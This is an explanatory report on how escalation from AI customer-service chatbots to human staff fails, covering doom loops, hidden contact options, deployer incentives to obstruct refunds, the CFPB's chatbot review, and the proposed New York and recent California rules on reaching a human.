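# When people cannot reach the human behind an AI system: how escalation paths fail and how to test them

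## What an escalation path is and the points at which it can fail

An escalation path is the route by which a case passes from an AI system to a person who can deal with it. People who need one include a bank customer disputing a charge in a chat window, a claimant whose benefit an algorithm has stopped, and a user whose account an automated filter has closed. The organisation that uses the AI system to serve or make decisions about these people is the *deployer*. Many deployers say that a human is available to talk to people or to review the system's decisions. Even when a deployer has formally arranged this, a large share of the people who try may not reach a human or get a review.

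### A disputed charge

Chadd Player, a customer in Utah, bought an audiobook through the Apple Books app and found that Apple had also charged him for the e-book. The disputed amount was $35. According to KSL's *Utah man says he can't get customer service from Apple*, a local news report, he messaged Apple to ask for a refund, and Apple refused both the request and his appeal. He then reached a supervisor who, by his account, agreed that the charge looked wrong but told him that an AI process had made the decision and that staff could not override it. An Apple representative suggested that he dispute the charge through his bank, and the bank returned the money. Days later, a purchase with Apple Pay failed because Apple had removed his debit card from the account. After about an hour and a half on the phone, he learned that disputing a charge gets an account blacklisted.

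This is one side of the story. Apple did not answer KSL's questions, including whether a human can ever override the AI's decisions.

In a working escalation path, the system recognizes Player's first message as a dispute and either refunds him or passes the case to an employee. The moment the employee takes over is the *handover*. The employee looks at the two purchases, agrees that one is a mistake and reverses it, and the account shows the refund with the card still attached. In the real case, Player reached a senior person but never anyone who could return the $35. A company that counted only how many customers reached a person would have counted him as a success.

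### Three promises that sound alike

"You can reach a person" may mean any of three things, and they fail in different ways.

An escalation path may let users reach a human whenever they ask for one, whether or not the AI system could have handled the problem. California adopted this kind of path by statute in September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), when a customer asks for a human, businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day.

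It may instead mean a person on failure, where the AI system handles the case until it no longer can and a human then steps in. Another California law, on food delivery platforms, takes this form. Customer Experience Dive reported that the platforms may keep using automation for complaints but must let customers connect promptly with a human representative when automation cannot address the issue. The weak point is the trigger. Users decide for themselves when to ask for a person on request, but here somebody or something has to detect that the system has failed, and a chatbot that has just given a fluent wrong answer may log the conversation as finished. Whoever takes over, on request or on failure, is a *human fallback*.

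It may also mean human review, in which a person examines what the AI system decided and can change it. Player requested this in the appeal, but it is not known whether anyone read it. A system has a *human in the loop* if a person must review or approve its output, before or after it takes effect. The *override rate* is the share of outputs that reviewers change. Claimants may never speak to the person who reviews their case, and a half-hour chat with a friendly employee may not involve any review.

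People confuse these promises even when they are reading the same document. On 20 October 2026 New York City proposed a rule on automated customer service. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reported that businesses would have to let customers choose to talk with a person instead, which is a person on request. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, described a duty to connect people quickly if the chatbot cannot fulfil their requests, which is a person on failure. The commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, gave a more detailed account that matches neither exactly. In this account, a business with no route to a human would be presumed in breach but could rebut the presumption. When staff are unavailable or the line is too long, the business could offer a substitute such as a contact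 form or a callback, which is much less than a customer who had read only the headlines might expect.

A single policy can make all three promises. The White House's non-binding 2022 text *Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback* said that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human where appropriate, and get timely human help if the system fails or if they want to contest its effects on them.

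A promise of access to a person can be more or less binding, depending on its source. Company policy is the weakest source. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI* reports that when the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a customer service bot, it said the aim was to automate simple requests and free staff for matters "that need empathy and experience". This implied that a person would help when the bot couldn't, but the bank could drop that policy at any time. A contract is firmer because a customer can hold the deployer to its wording, though the deployer usually writes that wording. Law is the only source a deployer can't withdraw, but it tends to include thresholds and exceptions, and it may require effort rather than a result, as California's statute does. The best-known legal source for human review is European Union data protection law, which gives people a right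 to human intervention in certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

### Five conditions

Whichever promise applies, five things have to go right in sequence for someone to get the human help they need: finding, recognition, waiting, answering and authority.

An escalation path fails if the user cannot find an option to reach a human. Sometimes there is none. Brinsa quotes an anonymous New Yorker who had to shout at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message, and who would have been content with a voicemail inbox. Sometimes the option appears on one screen but not on another. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5991800*, a British ruling on a disputed card payment, the service status showed the chat in Barclaycard's app as working, but the customer said he got a message that it was unavailable while changes were under way. He eventually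 reached an adviser by phone. An interface can also contain the option but make it hard to find. A design that steers people away from a choice they would otherwise make is called a *dark pattern*.

Escalation can fail at *recognition*, when the system does not register the user's words as a request for a person, or as a dispute at all. According to *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report by the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, a chatbot or a tightly scripted employee may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5940602* dealt in part with one customer's difficulty in logging a dispute through live chat in June 2025. A clear request can also go to the wrong channel. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5841626*, a customer of the app-based bank Revolut emailed to ask for a phone call about his complaint, citing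 his vulnerability. Revolut replied that the matter was outside the email team's scope and that he should use the in-app chat. The ombudsman accepted that the email team could not take the complaint forward, and found no record of a request for a call during the original claim. The claim file therefore held no request for a call, although he had asked for one by email. When recognition fails repeatedly, the user is in a *doom loop*, a cycle of unhelpful automated answers with no exit to a person.

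An escalation path can fail at the waiting stage, when the user has to stay until someone is free. Resolver's *Artificial Incompetence* includes the account of a consumer who suspected a scam and needed 25 minutes to reach a person at the retailer Boots and about 45 minutes to reach one at Action Fraud, a British fraud reporting service, before starting again with the bank. This consumer was trying to stop money from leaving an account and so had a strong reason to keep waiting. Someone seeking a $35 refund has less reason to. *Sludge* is friction, such as waiting, forms and repeated steps, that keeps people from getting what they want or are owed. *Abandonment* is leaving a queue or procedure before being served.

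An escalation path fails if no human answers. The *reach rate* is the share of people asking for a human who get through to one within a stated time. Few deployers publish it, and the outside figures are rough. *AI in banking apps*, a survey by the payments company DECTA, covered 1,162 people whose payments had been blocked. It found a wide gap between the help people chose and the help they got. Of those surveyed, 56.6% turned first to human chat in the app and 12.0% to the chatbot, but 76.3% dealt with a chatbot at some point and only 19.2% dealt with a human throughout. DECTA has a commercial interest in the subject, and its figures don't show why people who wanted human chat got a bot. The option may have been missing, the request may have been misread, or no staff were available.

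*Authority.* The human who answers has to be able to change the outcome. Player's supervisor could not. In the Resolver account, the Boots employee was vague and suggested Action Fraud, Action Fraud opened a case and suggested the bank, and the bank's agent said she didn't deal with this kind of matter and transferred the call. Each conversation would count as a connection to a human. California's new statute has the same gap, at least on its face, because it defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support, without requiring that the person be able to issue a refund.

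### How small losses multiply

Suppose 1,000 people have a problem that only a human can fix. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Share of those still on the path who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 80% | 800 |
| Recognition | 80% | 640 |
| Waiting | 70% | 448 |
| Answering and authority together | 60% | 269 |

Multiplying the four rates gives 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.2688, so about 27% of the people who need help get it, even though no single row looks disastrous. For example, the manager in charge of the menu design could correctly report that four in five users find the button.

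Fixing only one condition would still leave most people without help. If everyone found the option, the share who get help would rise only to about 34%. If instead everyone who waited reached someone able to act, it would be about 45%. For nine in ten people to get help, each of the five conditions would have to hold about 98% of the time, assuming all five are equally likely to hold.

Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one refers to the people who got past the previous condition. People who persist through a bad menu are probably more stubborn than average, so they may also wait longer. A waiting figure from a different group of users would then give the wrong result.

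The same invented path can also produce statistics that look quite good. If the 60% in the last row is made up of 75% who get an answer and, among those, 80% whose answerer has authority, then 336 people speak to a human. Ignoring the time limit, the reach rate is 336 out of the 800 who asked, or 42%. But a system that fails to recognise a request will probably not log it, and out of the 640 logged requests the rate is 52.5%. The *containment rate*, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human employee, whether or not the problem was solved, is about 66%. Everyone in this example needed a human, so each contained contact is a person who got no help. Brinsa objects to containment as a measure of success because a customer who gives up looks the same on the dashboard as one who left satisfied.

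An outside auditor can measure how often an escalation path fails by using *test contacts*, which are calls, chats or appeals the auditor makes while posing as an ordinary user. The auditor knows what they asked for and when, so they can count requests missing from the logs. It is harder to test whether the human has the authority to correct a problem, because the test contact must include something to correct.

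The example assumes a single attempt. In practice people try again, and some get through on the second or third attempt, but retrying does little for someone like Player, who was blocked by a rule about what staff could do. Others bypass the deployer, as Player did by going to his bank. That option may still depend on the path that failed. In a New Zealand case, the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank overlooked key element of customer's complaint*, a customer wanted a card payment reversed, and his bank asked for evidence that he had first tried to settle the matter with the merchant. His only contact with the merchant had been one exchange with its website chatbot, and the bank had not clearly explained why the evidence mattered.

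### Intent, neglect and misjudgement

A deployer may block the path on purpose. Samuel Levine, who heads New York City's consumer protection department, said when he presented the proposed rule that companies "have hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" and to stymie refunds, Sundaram reported. The CFPB said more cautiously that blocking the path may be an intentional choice by firms that want to raise revenue or limit write-offs. Levine was arguing for his own rule and the CFPB was describing a possibility, so neither statement proves that a particular company did this on purpose.

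An escalation path can fail through neglect, without anyone intending it. For example, an update might break the chat button that leads to staff when nobody is responsible for checking it. The Barclaycard customer's chat may have been unavailable for this kind of reason or because of a brief, properly managed outage, and he had no way to know which.

An escalation path can also fail because a company honestly misjudges demand. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles, saying its bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. It reversed the decision within weeks. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the bank had to concede that calls had risen, with managers resorting to overtime and team leaders answering phones. A spokesperson called the cuts an "error" and said the bank had not adequately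 considered all the relevant business factors. The quick reversal fits a bad forecast better than a scheme to keep customers away, although the bank's financial interest in the cuts may have kept it from looking hard for reasons against them.

A caller can't tell whether the deployer wanted the queue, forgot about it or expected it to be shorter, and is missing the same $35 in each case. That is a good reason to define terms such as dark pattern and sludge by their effect on people, and to measure a path by how many people get through. Motive matters more for the remedy. A penalty may change the behaviour of a firm that profits from the obstruction, whereas a firm that misjudged its call volumes mostly needs better forecasts and some spare staff. The categories also blur over time. A staffing mistake that a deployer leaves in place after months of complaints is neglect, and neglect that continues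 because it saves the deployer money is hard to tell from intent.

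## Why a deployer may gain when few people reach a human

When most users of an escalation path never reach a human, the deployer pays for less staff time and usually pays out fewer refunds. In disputes about money, the saving on refunds is probably larger, although staff time gets most of the attention.

### Staff time and unpaid refunds

There is little public data on what a customer contact costs. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) cites a 2020 estimate that a chatbot saves up to $0.70 per customer interaction. The newsletter Business Analytics Review reports that cost per transaction at the Swedish payments company Klarna fell from $0.32 to $0.19 in the two years to late 2025. That figure presumably averages support costs over all purchases, including the many that never lead to a query, so it isn't the cost of a single chat.

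Take the invented path from the previous section, where 1,000 people need a human, 336 speak to one and 269 get help. Suppose the deployer owes each of the 1,000 a $35 refund. If each avoided contact saves $0.70, keeping 664 people away from staff saves about $465. The deployer also keeps the $25,585 it owes to the 731 people who get no help. Even if each avoided contact saved $7, the unpaid refunds would be worth more than five times the savings on staff.

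The containment rate doesn't show this, because it also counts customers who gave up. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people to recall a recent customer service episode. Chatbots had resolved 34% to 42% of requests, and live agents 79% to 87%. If a bot of that quality had a containment rate of 66%, customers in at least 24 of every 100 contacts would leave without getting a solution or reaching a human. The gap may have narrowed, since today's bots are probably better than the ones these people remembered, but a manager whose bonus depends on containment has little reason to check.

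Brinsa explains on his site Chatbots Behaving Badly that New York City's proposed rule would require businesses to report how many interactions ended in a resolution without a transfer, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure would include customers who come back, but not those who have given up for good.

Cheap machine time also delays the handover to a human. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a mathematical study of support desks, notes that a chatbot's time costs almost nothing, so it tries every solution its developer has programmed before it transfers the customer. A human agent's time costs wages, which is a reason to pass a hard request on sooner. In either case, the deployer doesn't pay for the time the customer loses.

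### The Dukes and Zhu model

Companies were saving on refunds this way before they had chatbots. The marketing scholars Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu describe the mechanism in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (*Marketing Science*, 2019). In *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), their account for general readers, they report studying customer service at more than a dozen finance, technology and travel companies, starting in 2015. Most of the companies had at least two levels of agents. One Indian call centre for a seller of language courses did not let its first-level agents give refunds. They could send a replacement or look up an order, but a caller who insisted on a refund had to phone the US headquarters during business hours.

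In the game-theoretic model, the firm and the customer each choose their best move given what the other will do. A first-level agent hears the complaint but has limited authority to pay, while a manager at the second level can pay more. Claims differ in severity, and some are false. Reaching the manager takes extra hassle, so a customer escalates only if the extra money is worth it. The firm designs its customer service knowing this.

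The main result is that a firm can make more profit with two levels of complaint handling than with one. Customers with less severe claims stop at the first level because they have too little left to gain, and some people with illegitimate claims drop out too. An earlier version, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), finds that two levels are more profitable only if customers' hassle costs are high enough. In that version, higher hassle costs also lead to higher prices and profits, and the firm gives first-level staff more authority over expensive products. The firm honours every legitimate complaint that a customer pursues, and it doesn't need to refuse anyone because the hassle of asking twice makes enough customers give up.

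The model can't show how many companies have built their call centres for this reason. Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* reported that the two researchers relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure customer service across industries.

### A simplified example

This example is much simpler than the published model. Each customer has a valid claim for $60. The firm offers $20 at the first level and pays in full at the second. The hassle cost of escalating is spread evenly across customers from $0 to $80. Escalating brings in another $40, so the half of customers whose hassle cost is below $40 escalate. The firm pays $60 to that half and $20 to the other, which averages $40 per customer instead of $60.

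A first offer of $20 also gives the lowest average payment. If the first offer is F dollars, the share of customers who escalate is (60 − F)/80 and the average payment is F + (60 − F)²/80.

| First offer | Share who escalate | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 75% | $45 |
| $20 | 50% | $40 |
| $40 | 25% | $45 |
| $60 | 0% | $60 |

Offering nothing costs the firm more than offering $20, because it drives more people to the manager.

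Customers lose more than the firm gains. Those who settle give up $40 each, and those who escalate go through an average of $20 worth of hassle to get what the firm owed them. The average loss across all customers is $30, while the firm saves $20 per customer. The $10 difference is wasted time and annoyance.

The saving depends on how much hassle people face. If every second-level call costs the firm $10, the $20 offer saves it $15 per claim instead of $20. At that call cost, if nobody's hassle cost more than $10, no first offer below $60 would save the firm anything. Now suppose that longer menus double everyone's hassle, so that it ranges from $0 to $160. Leaving aside the cost of calls, the firm then pays least by offering nothing at first, and its average payment falls to $22.50. A deployer with a chatbot can make that kind of change at very little cost by adding a few more questions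 before the handover.

Real customers also have to guess whether the second level will pay. Chadd Player, the Apple customer, reached a supervisor and still got nothing from Apple. Dukes and Zhu point to studies suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face more hassle when they complain. If so, they would get less on average from a tiered structure.

### The case for a gatekeeper

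Deployers can also have honest reasons to limit what the first level can pay. A customer who must bring a defective laptop to the shop can't easily make a false claim about one that works. Staff are scarce, and each password reset an employee handles delays help for somebody with a stolen card. Bots usually answer faster. In Kagan and colleagues' survey, 77% to 79% of chatbot users waited less than a minute, against 24% to 33% of those who used a live agent.

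The best-known figures in favour of bots come from Klarna, which announced in 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that they resolved their errands in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

Klarna also said that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Each agent would have to handle about 3,300 conversations a month, or roughly 150 per working day, which at 11 minutes each would take more than 27 hours. Perhaps staff handled several chats at once, or the 11 minutes included waiting, or many of the bot's conversations were very short. The drop in repeat inquiries is also ambiguous, because people stop coming back when their problem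 is solved or when they give up.

One outside test suggests that Klarna's bot was limited but fairly harmless. The tech writer Gergely Orosz, quoted in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025), found it "underwhelming" because it recited the company's documents and then quickly passed him to human support. A customer with a real dispute loses little from such a short delay.

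### Would people choose the chatbot?

Kagan and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether people avoid a chatbot even when it would save them time. For the first, they recruited 771 people online, 597 of whom passed the checks. Each made 33 choices between two channels. The live agent channel had a wait followed by certain resolution. The chatbot channel had no wait but a known chance of failure, and if it failed, the participant queued for a second server who always resolved the request. If every stage takes 20 seconds and the chatbot succeeds half the time, both channels take 40 seconds on average.

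The researchers varied the chatbot's speed, its success rate (from 25% to 75%) and the wait after a failure. In each set of 11 choices, the chatbot channel was faster in five, slower in five and equal in one. Participants received a fixed payment and had to sit through three of their choices in real time, so they had a reason to pick the faster channel.

Someone who cared only about time would pick the chatbot channel 5.5 times out of 11. When the researchers removed the labels and the element of chance, so that this channel just had two stages, participants picked it 4.47 times, or 4.32 times with all durations doubled. Splitting the service in two was enough to put people off, and putting the uncertainty back lowered uptake further. Naming the channels "Live Agent" and "Chatbot" made a significant difference only with the longer durations, and in a pre-test where the two worked identically,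 56 of 113 people chose the human. Most of the reluctance, which the paper calls *gatekeeper aversion*, was about the risk of being passed on.

A second experiment, with 427 people who passed the checks, tested two remedies. Showing the average total time in each channel raised chatbot uptake by as much as 20 percentage points when durations were long, but hardly at all when they were short. With short durations, it worked better to have the bot say when it had no solution. In choices where the bot was the faster option, this drew 5 to 10 percentage points more users than a bot that always proposed something.

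Participants in these experiments had no real problem to solve, waited only seconds, and always reached a resolution. Actual chatbots do not guarantee a resolution, so aversion may well be stronger outside the laboratory.

The researchers estimated that moving customers slightly up the queue for a live agent after the bot fails them would cut staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7%. The largest estimated cut across all their remedies was 19.7%. People who expect to reach a human quickly after a failure are more willing to try the bot first. The published version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, adds that a company that fails to anticipate customers' aversion to chatbots can end up with higher costs.

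This gives the deployer the opposite incentive from the Dukes and Zhu model. A deployer should make the human fallback quick if it wants to save on wages, but slow if it wants to save on refunds. Most deployers would like to save on both, so their incentive depends largely on the request. A deployer gains nothing by obstructing a customer who has forgotten a password, but it may avoid a refund by obstructing one who disputes a charge. A high average reach rate could therefore hide a low one for disputes.

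### Companies that reversed course

Klarna had stopped hiring and boasted about it. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always have a human if they wanted one. But Ivanova reported that the new hiring amounted to two freelance agents in a pilot scheme, and a Klarna spokesperson told her that the company was "very much still AI-first". On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the AI agent now did the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. ITPro reported that he had also told a London audience that human customer service is "always going to be a VIP thing", which is hard to reconcile with his promise of a human for any customer who wants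 one.

The pressure on the Commonwealth Bank of Australia to reverse its job cuts came from employees. According to *WIN*, a notice on the Finance Sector Union's website, staff could see that calls were rising, and the union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal for not being open about call volumes. The bank told Information Age that it had apologised to the employees concerned and "should have been more thorough". Customers could not see the call figures and had no union to represent them. If staff had not objected, the bank might have taken much longer to admit that it needed them.

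More companies have rehired since. In October, Bussewitz (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, that such reversals are now nicknamed the "AI boomerang". She added that nobody knows how common they are, partly because companies don't always announce them. Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger were among those that announced new AI-related cuts in 2026. The well-known reversals are a poor sample, because they became public through a chief executive's interview or a union's complaints, and a company that puts up with long queues without comment doesn't get reported on.

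### Customers who cannot leave

Bad service also has drawbacks for a company. In a survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) found that only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience. MSI's *Customer Frustration by Design?*, a summary of the Dukes and Zhu paper, warns that deliberate frustration can damage a firm's reputation and eventually its profits. Zhu expects firms to invest in service while they are fighting for market share. RetailWire quotes him as saying he suspects that even Amazon's service will decline once it has secured its position.

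This correction is weak where customers can't compare deployers or can't leave. People choose a bank long before they have a dispute with it, and few deployers publish a reach rate that customers could compare. In *Why is customer service so bad?*, Dukes and Zhu cite a survey in which consumers were most frustrated with airlines and with internet, cable and telephone providers. They argue that companies with few competitors may find it worthwhile to alienate angry customers. Their example is United Airlines, which lost no noticeable market share after a 2017 video showed a passenger being violently removed from one of its planes.

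A benefit claimant cannot switch to a competing agency. Agencies don't make profits, but they have budgets, and a benefit that nobody manages to claim costs them nothing. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) notes that some governments tolerate or even deliberately maintain burdens that keep people from applying.

### When customers send their own AI agents

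All of this assumes that a person bears the hassle. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes customers who are beginning to send AI agents to make claims, complain and wait on hold for them. In November, Klarna announced its own personal assistant to take over customers' admin, and opened a waiting list (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

Customers can avoid the hassle of waiting on hold by having an AI agent do it for them. In the $60 example, suppose half the customers have agents that reduce their hassle to zero. Those customers all escalate and get $60. The firm's average payment rises from $40 to $50, and all its remaining savings come from customers without an agent.

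Firms can respond to AI assistants by making it harder to cancel. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. The contract included a pre-ticked extra of up to $12 that a renter could cancel online before a deadline. Renters on their own cancelled it in time on 36% of rentals, compared with 97% for renters whose assistant had authority to act. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, the rate for renters with such an assistant was at most 13%.

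Few sellers in the simulation chose to obstruct, and most raised prices instead. Assistants cut their users' spending by $13.70 per rental day when the sellers' behaviour was held fixed, and by $8.70 once the sellers could adapt. Renters without an assistant did not pay detectably more. These amounts may not carry over to real markets, because the simulated renters read the fine print on more than 80% of days, while field tracking has found that at most 1% of real shoppers open a licence agreement. The phone-only result would not apply to an assistant that can hold a phone conversation.

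A deployer could also refuse to deal with agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that organisations admit only registered agents, much as a bank checks the identity of new customers, and argues that the customer would gain a verifiable record of what the agent did. Anyone whose agent isn't registered would have to deal with the hassle themselves again.

Public agencies have more reason to worry about volume. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand to AI. Some German social courts, for example, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. In almost every case, people used a language model to write the text and handled the rest of the procedure themselves. The method can't establish that AI caused the increases. Agencies can hire staff or redesign the service,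 but they can introduce fees, request limits and in-person appointments much faster. Those measures also burden claimants who have never used an AI agent.

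## Hidden options and chatbots that do not let go

A deployer with plenty of staff can still use the layout of a help page or the script of a chatbot to keep most customers from reaching them. This costs very little, and outsiders often find it hard to distinguish from clumsy design.

### Where the exit goes

The simplest way to hide the option of human help is to leave out the contact link. The help page then offers articles, a search box and perhaps a chatbot that links back to the articles. One customer told the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, that an app had sent them to an FAQ page too general for their problem. The app's chatbot seemed to draw its answers from the same page. The app also offered email, but the customer needed a quicker reply.

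Some companies put the contact option behind a login. One person complained to the CFPB about a debt collector demanding money the person said they did not owe. The phone line kept asking for account details and the online chat kept sending them to a login page, but they had no account. A designer who thought only about account holders could have built this by accident, but it shuts out people the collector has pursued by mistake, who are the most likely to need a human.

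A company can also place its phone number several pages deep and still truthfully say that the number is on its website. Suppose 85% of people pick the right link on each page. About 72% of them will find a number that is two links from the home page, and about 52% will find one that is four links away.

Other chatbots offer a human only after they have failed a few times. That is sensible if the bot solves most problems quickly, but whether a customer reaches a human depends on what the software counts as a failure. The CFPB explains that a rule-based bot looks for keywords and sends back preset responses. If it registers a failure only when no keyword matches, a customer who types "your late fee is wrong" gets the article on late fees, and the software records a success. The customer could rephrase the complaint many times and never be offered a human, even though a few messages of gibberish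 would trigger the offer.

Asking for an agent may bring up another menu. A single question about the topic can help route the caller to the right team, but a menu that leads back to itself doesn't help someone who has already asked for a person. Sundaram reported that New York City's proposed rule on automated customer service would bar companies from repeatedly sending customers to menus that don't answer their questions. According to Brinsa, the rule describes the exit as one step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in line for a human and gives an estimated wait. The rule would cover old phone menus as well as AI systems.

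Some chatbots send customers back to an earlier step instead of connecting them to a human. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* describes how Amy Pollick contacted PayPal after hackers emptied her account. An automated assistant said that it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a human. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer word for word. This happened four times. The assistant had introduced itself as still in beta testing, so the loop is at least as likely to have been a fault as a deliberate design. A chat that times out and restarts has much the same effect, and the customer also has to explain the problem again.

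A company can also present a second bot as a person. The CFPB noted that banks sometimes give their chatbots human names. Customers who believe they have reached a person stop looking for one, and they may take the bot's refusal as the company's considered answer. New York City's proposal would make it a deceptive practice not to disclose an automated system at the start of an interaction, according to *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie. That disclosure would not stop a bot from later claiming that a human colleague is taking over.

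### The CFPB's review of bank chatbots

The most detailed official account of these problems in the United States is the CFPB's June 2023 review. Staff looked at which chatbots banks used and read customers' complaints to the agency. The ten largest US commercial banks all had a chatbot. More than 98 million people, about 37% of the population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and the review cited a projection of 110.9 million users by 2026.

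The complaints show how a small access problem can cost a customer money. One customer had a credit card payment due that day, but the virtual assistant kept sending them in circles. They expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record, despite what they described as an excellent payment history.

Another customer was trying to refinance a mortgage, but the lender could not obtain their credit report because it appeared to be frozen. According to the credit agency's website and automated phone line, it was not. For two weeks the customer and the mortgage company tried to reach a live representative who could explain the discrepancy. The review's general point is that a bot that can only repeat what is in a company's system cannot help customers who dispute that information. The bot would need some way to investigate the record or pass the case to someone who can, and better language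 skills would not provide that.

In a third complaint, a customer used a bank's chat service to dispute a transaction. The first agent said they would open a dispute and that a conditional credit would arrive within 48 hours. Neither happened. A second agent confirmed that the first had not opened the dispute and made the same promise, again without result. When the customer wrote to the CFPB, they were chatting with a third agent and had found no way to contact anyone "who can actually resolve the situation". The CFPB used this complaint to illustrate the limits of chatbots, but the customer called them agents, and they may have been people working from a script, which would have left the customer just as stuck.

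Some groups are more likely than others to have trouble getting past a chatbot. The CFPB found that people with limited English have particular difficulty using bots that respond only to certain phrasing. PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog* reported that older customers may also get stuck in a loop without reaching a human agent.

The review is good evidence that doom loops existed, but weak evidence of how common they were. It reported complaints from "several" customers. People who complain to a federal agency are unusually persistent, and the review could not include anyone who gave up earlier. The review also cited a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% needed a human after the bot failed them. Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023) traced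 the 78% figure to UJET, which sells contact centre software and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

In 2023 much of the industry still used decision trees and keyword lists, which often misread customers' requests. Today's language models understand requests much better, but a bot can understand a request for a human and still have no way to grant it. In March 2026 the advocacy group Protect Borrowers (2026) wrote to the CFPB about Bilt, a credit card company that had adopted AI agents for customer service. Borrowers alleged that they had run into doom loops and dead ends there too.

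### From a federal plan to a city rule

When the CFPB published the review, it reminded financial companies that existing law requires them to respond to disputes and questions. It later planned a rule against customer service doom loops at financial institutions. Consumer Reports sent the agency a memo on the plans, recommending stronger standards for chatbots and phone menus.

No rule from the plan was in force by October 2026, when New York City proposed its own. Gold wrote that the city could become the first place in the country to protect consumers from doom loops, and Sundaram reported that the mayor's administration called the proposal the first of its kind. California had passed its law on access to a human a month earlier, so the administration's claim is true only if it refers to rules aimed specifically at doom loops.

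The CFPB has made the evidence behind its 2023 review harder to use. It received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the 3.2 million of 2024. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that the agency blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for abusing the portal and began changing it. By September it had also made customers' written descriptions of their problems harder to see. Tal (2026) criticised that decision in *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data is a major mistake* because companies learn from those descriptions too. The 2023 review quoted such descriptions at length, and they revealed that a debt collector's chat was sending people without accounts to a login page, which a count of complaints by company or product would not have shown.

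New York's proposal draws on newer research by Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). Protect Borrowers was already campaigning against doom loops when it wrote to the CFPB about Bilt, so it has a stake in the findings. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November.

The proposed fines are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Chadd Player, the Apple customer, was trying to get back $35, so a first fine equals fifteen refunds of that size. Whether the fines would deter a large company depends on how the city counts violations. They would add up quickly if each customer caught in a loop counted as a separate violation, but if a badly designed menu counted only once, a company could save far more in refunds than it paid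 in fines.

### Experiments on dark patterns

Complaints can't show how many people would have reached a human through a better interface. That takes an experiment that randomly assigns people to different designs. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz published the best-known experiments of this kind on dark patterns in 2021, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*.

In their first study, nearly 2,000 American adults answered questions about privacy. The researchers then told them they had been signed up for an identity theft protection plan that was free at first and then had a monthly fee. Everyone could accept or decline the same offer, but declining took more effort in some groups than in others.

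| Group | What declining involved | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Choosing "decline" | about 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | Passing over a "recommended" button, then confirming the refusal and giving a reason | about 26% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | All of that, plus pages of text with a countdown and a confusingly worded final question | about 42% |

Participants were randomly assigned to the designs, so the design caused the differences. Mild dark patterns more than doubled acceptance of the plan, and aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it. The aggressive version also annoyed people, while the mild version provoked little backlash, so a company that cares about its reputation may do better with the mild version. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version. In a second study of individual techniques, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction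 worked particularly well. The plan's price had little influence on what people chose.

Hidden information, such as a buried phone number, also keeps customers from reaching staff, as does obstruction, such as a menu that follows a request for an agent. Techniques that stop people from declining an offer probably also affect people looking for a contact link.

The effect may differ in size when people are trying to reach a human, since most experiments on dark patterns concern buying, cancelling or consenting to data collection. It could be smaller because customers who give up still have the problem they started with, unlike survey participants who give in to an offer. Someone whose account has been emptied will probably push through more screens than someone declining a protection plan. But the effect could also be larger, because customers face more obstacles in a real doom loop than in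 Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. They also may not know whether there is a human to reach, whereas people declining an offer know that they can decline.

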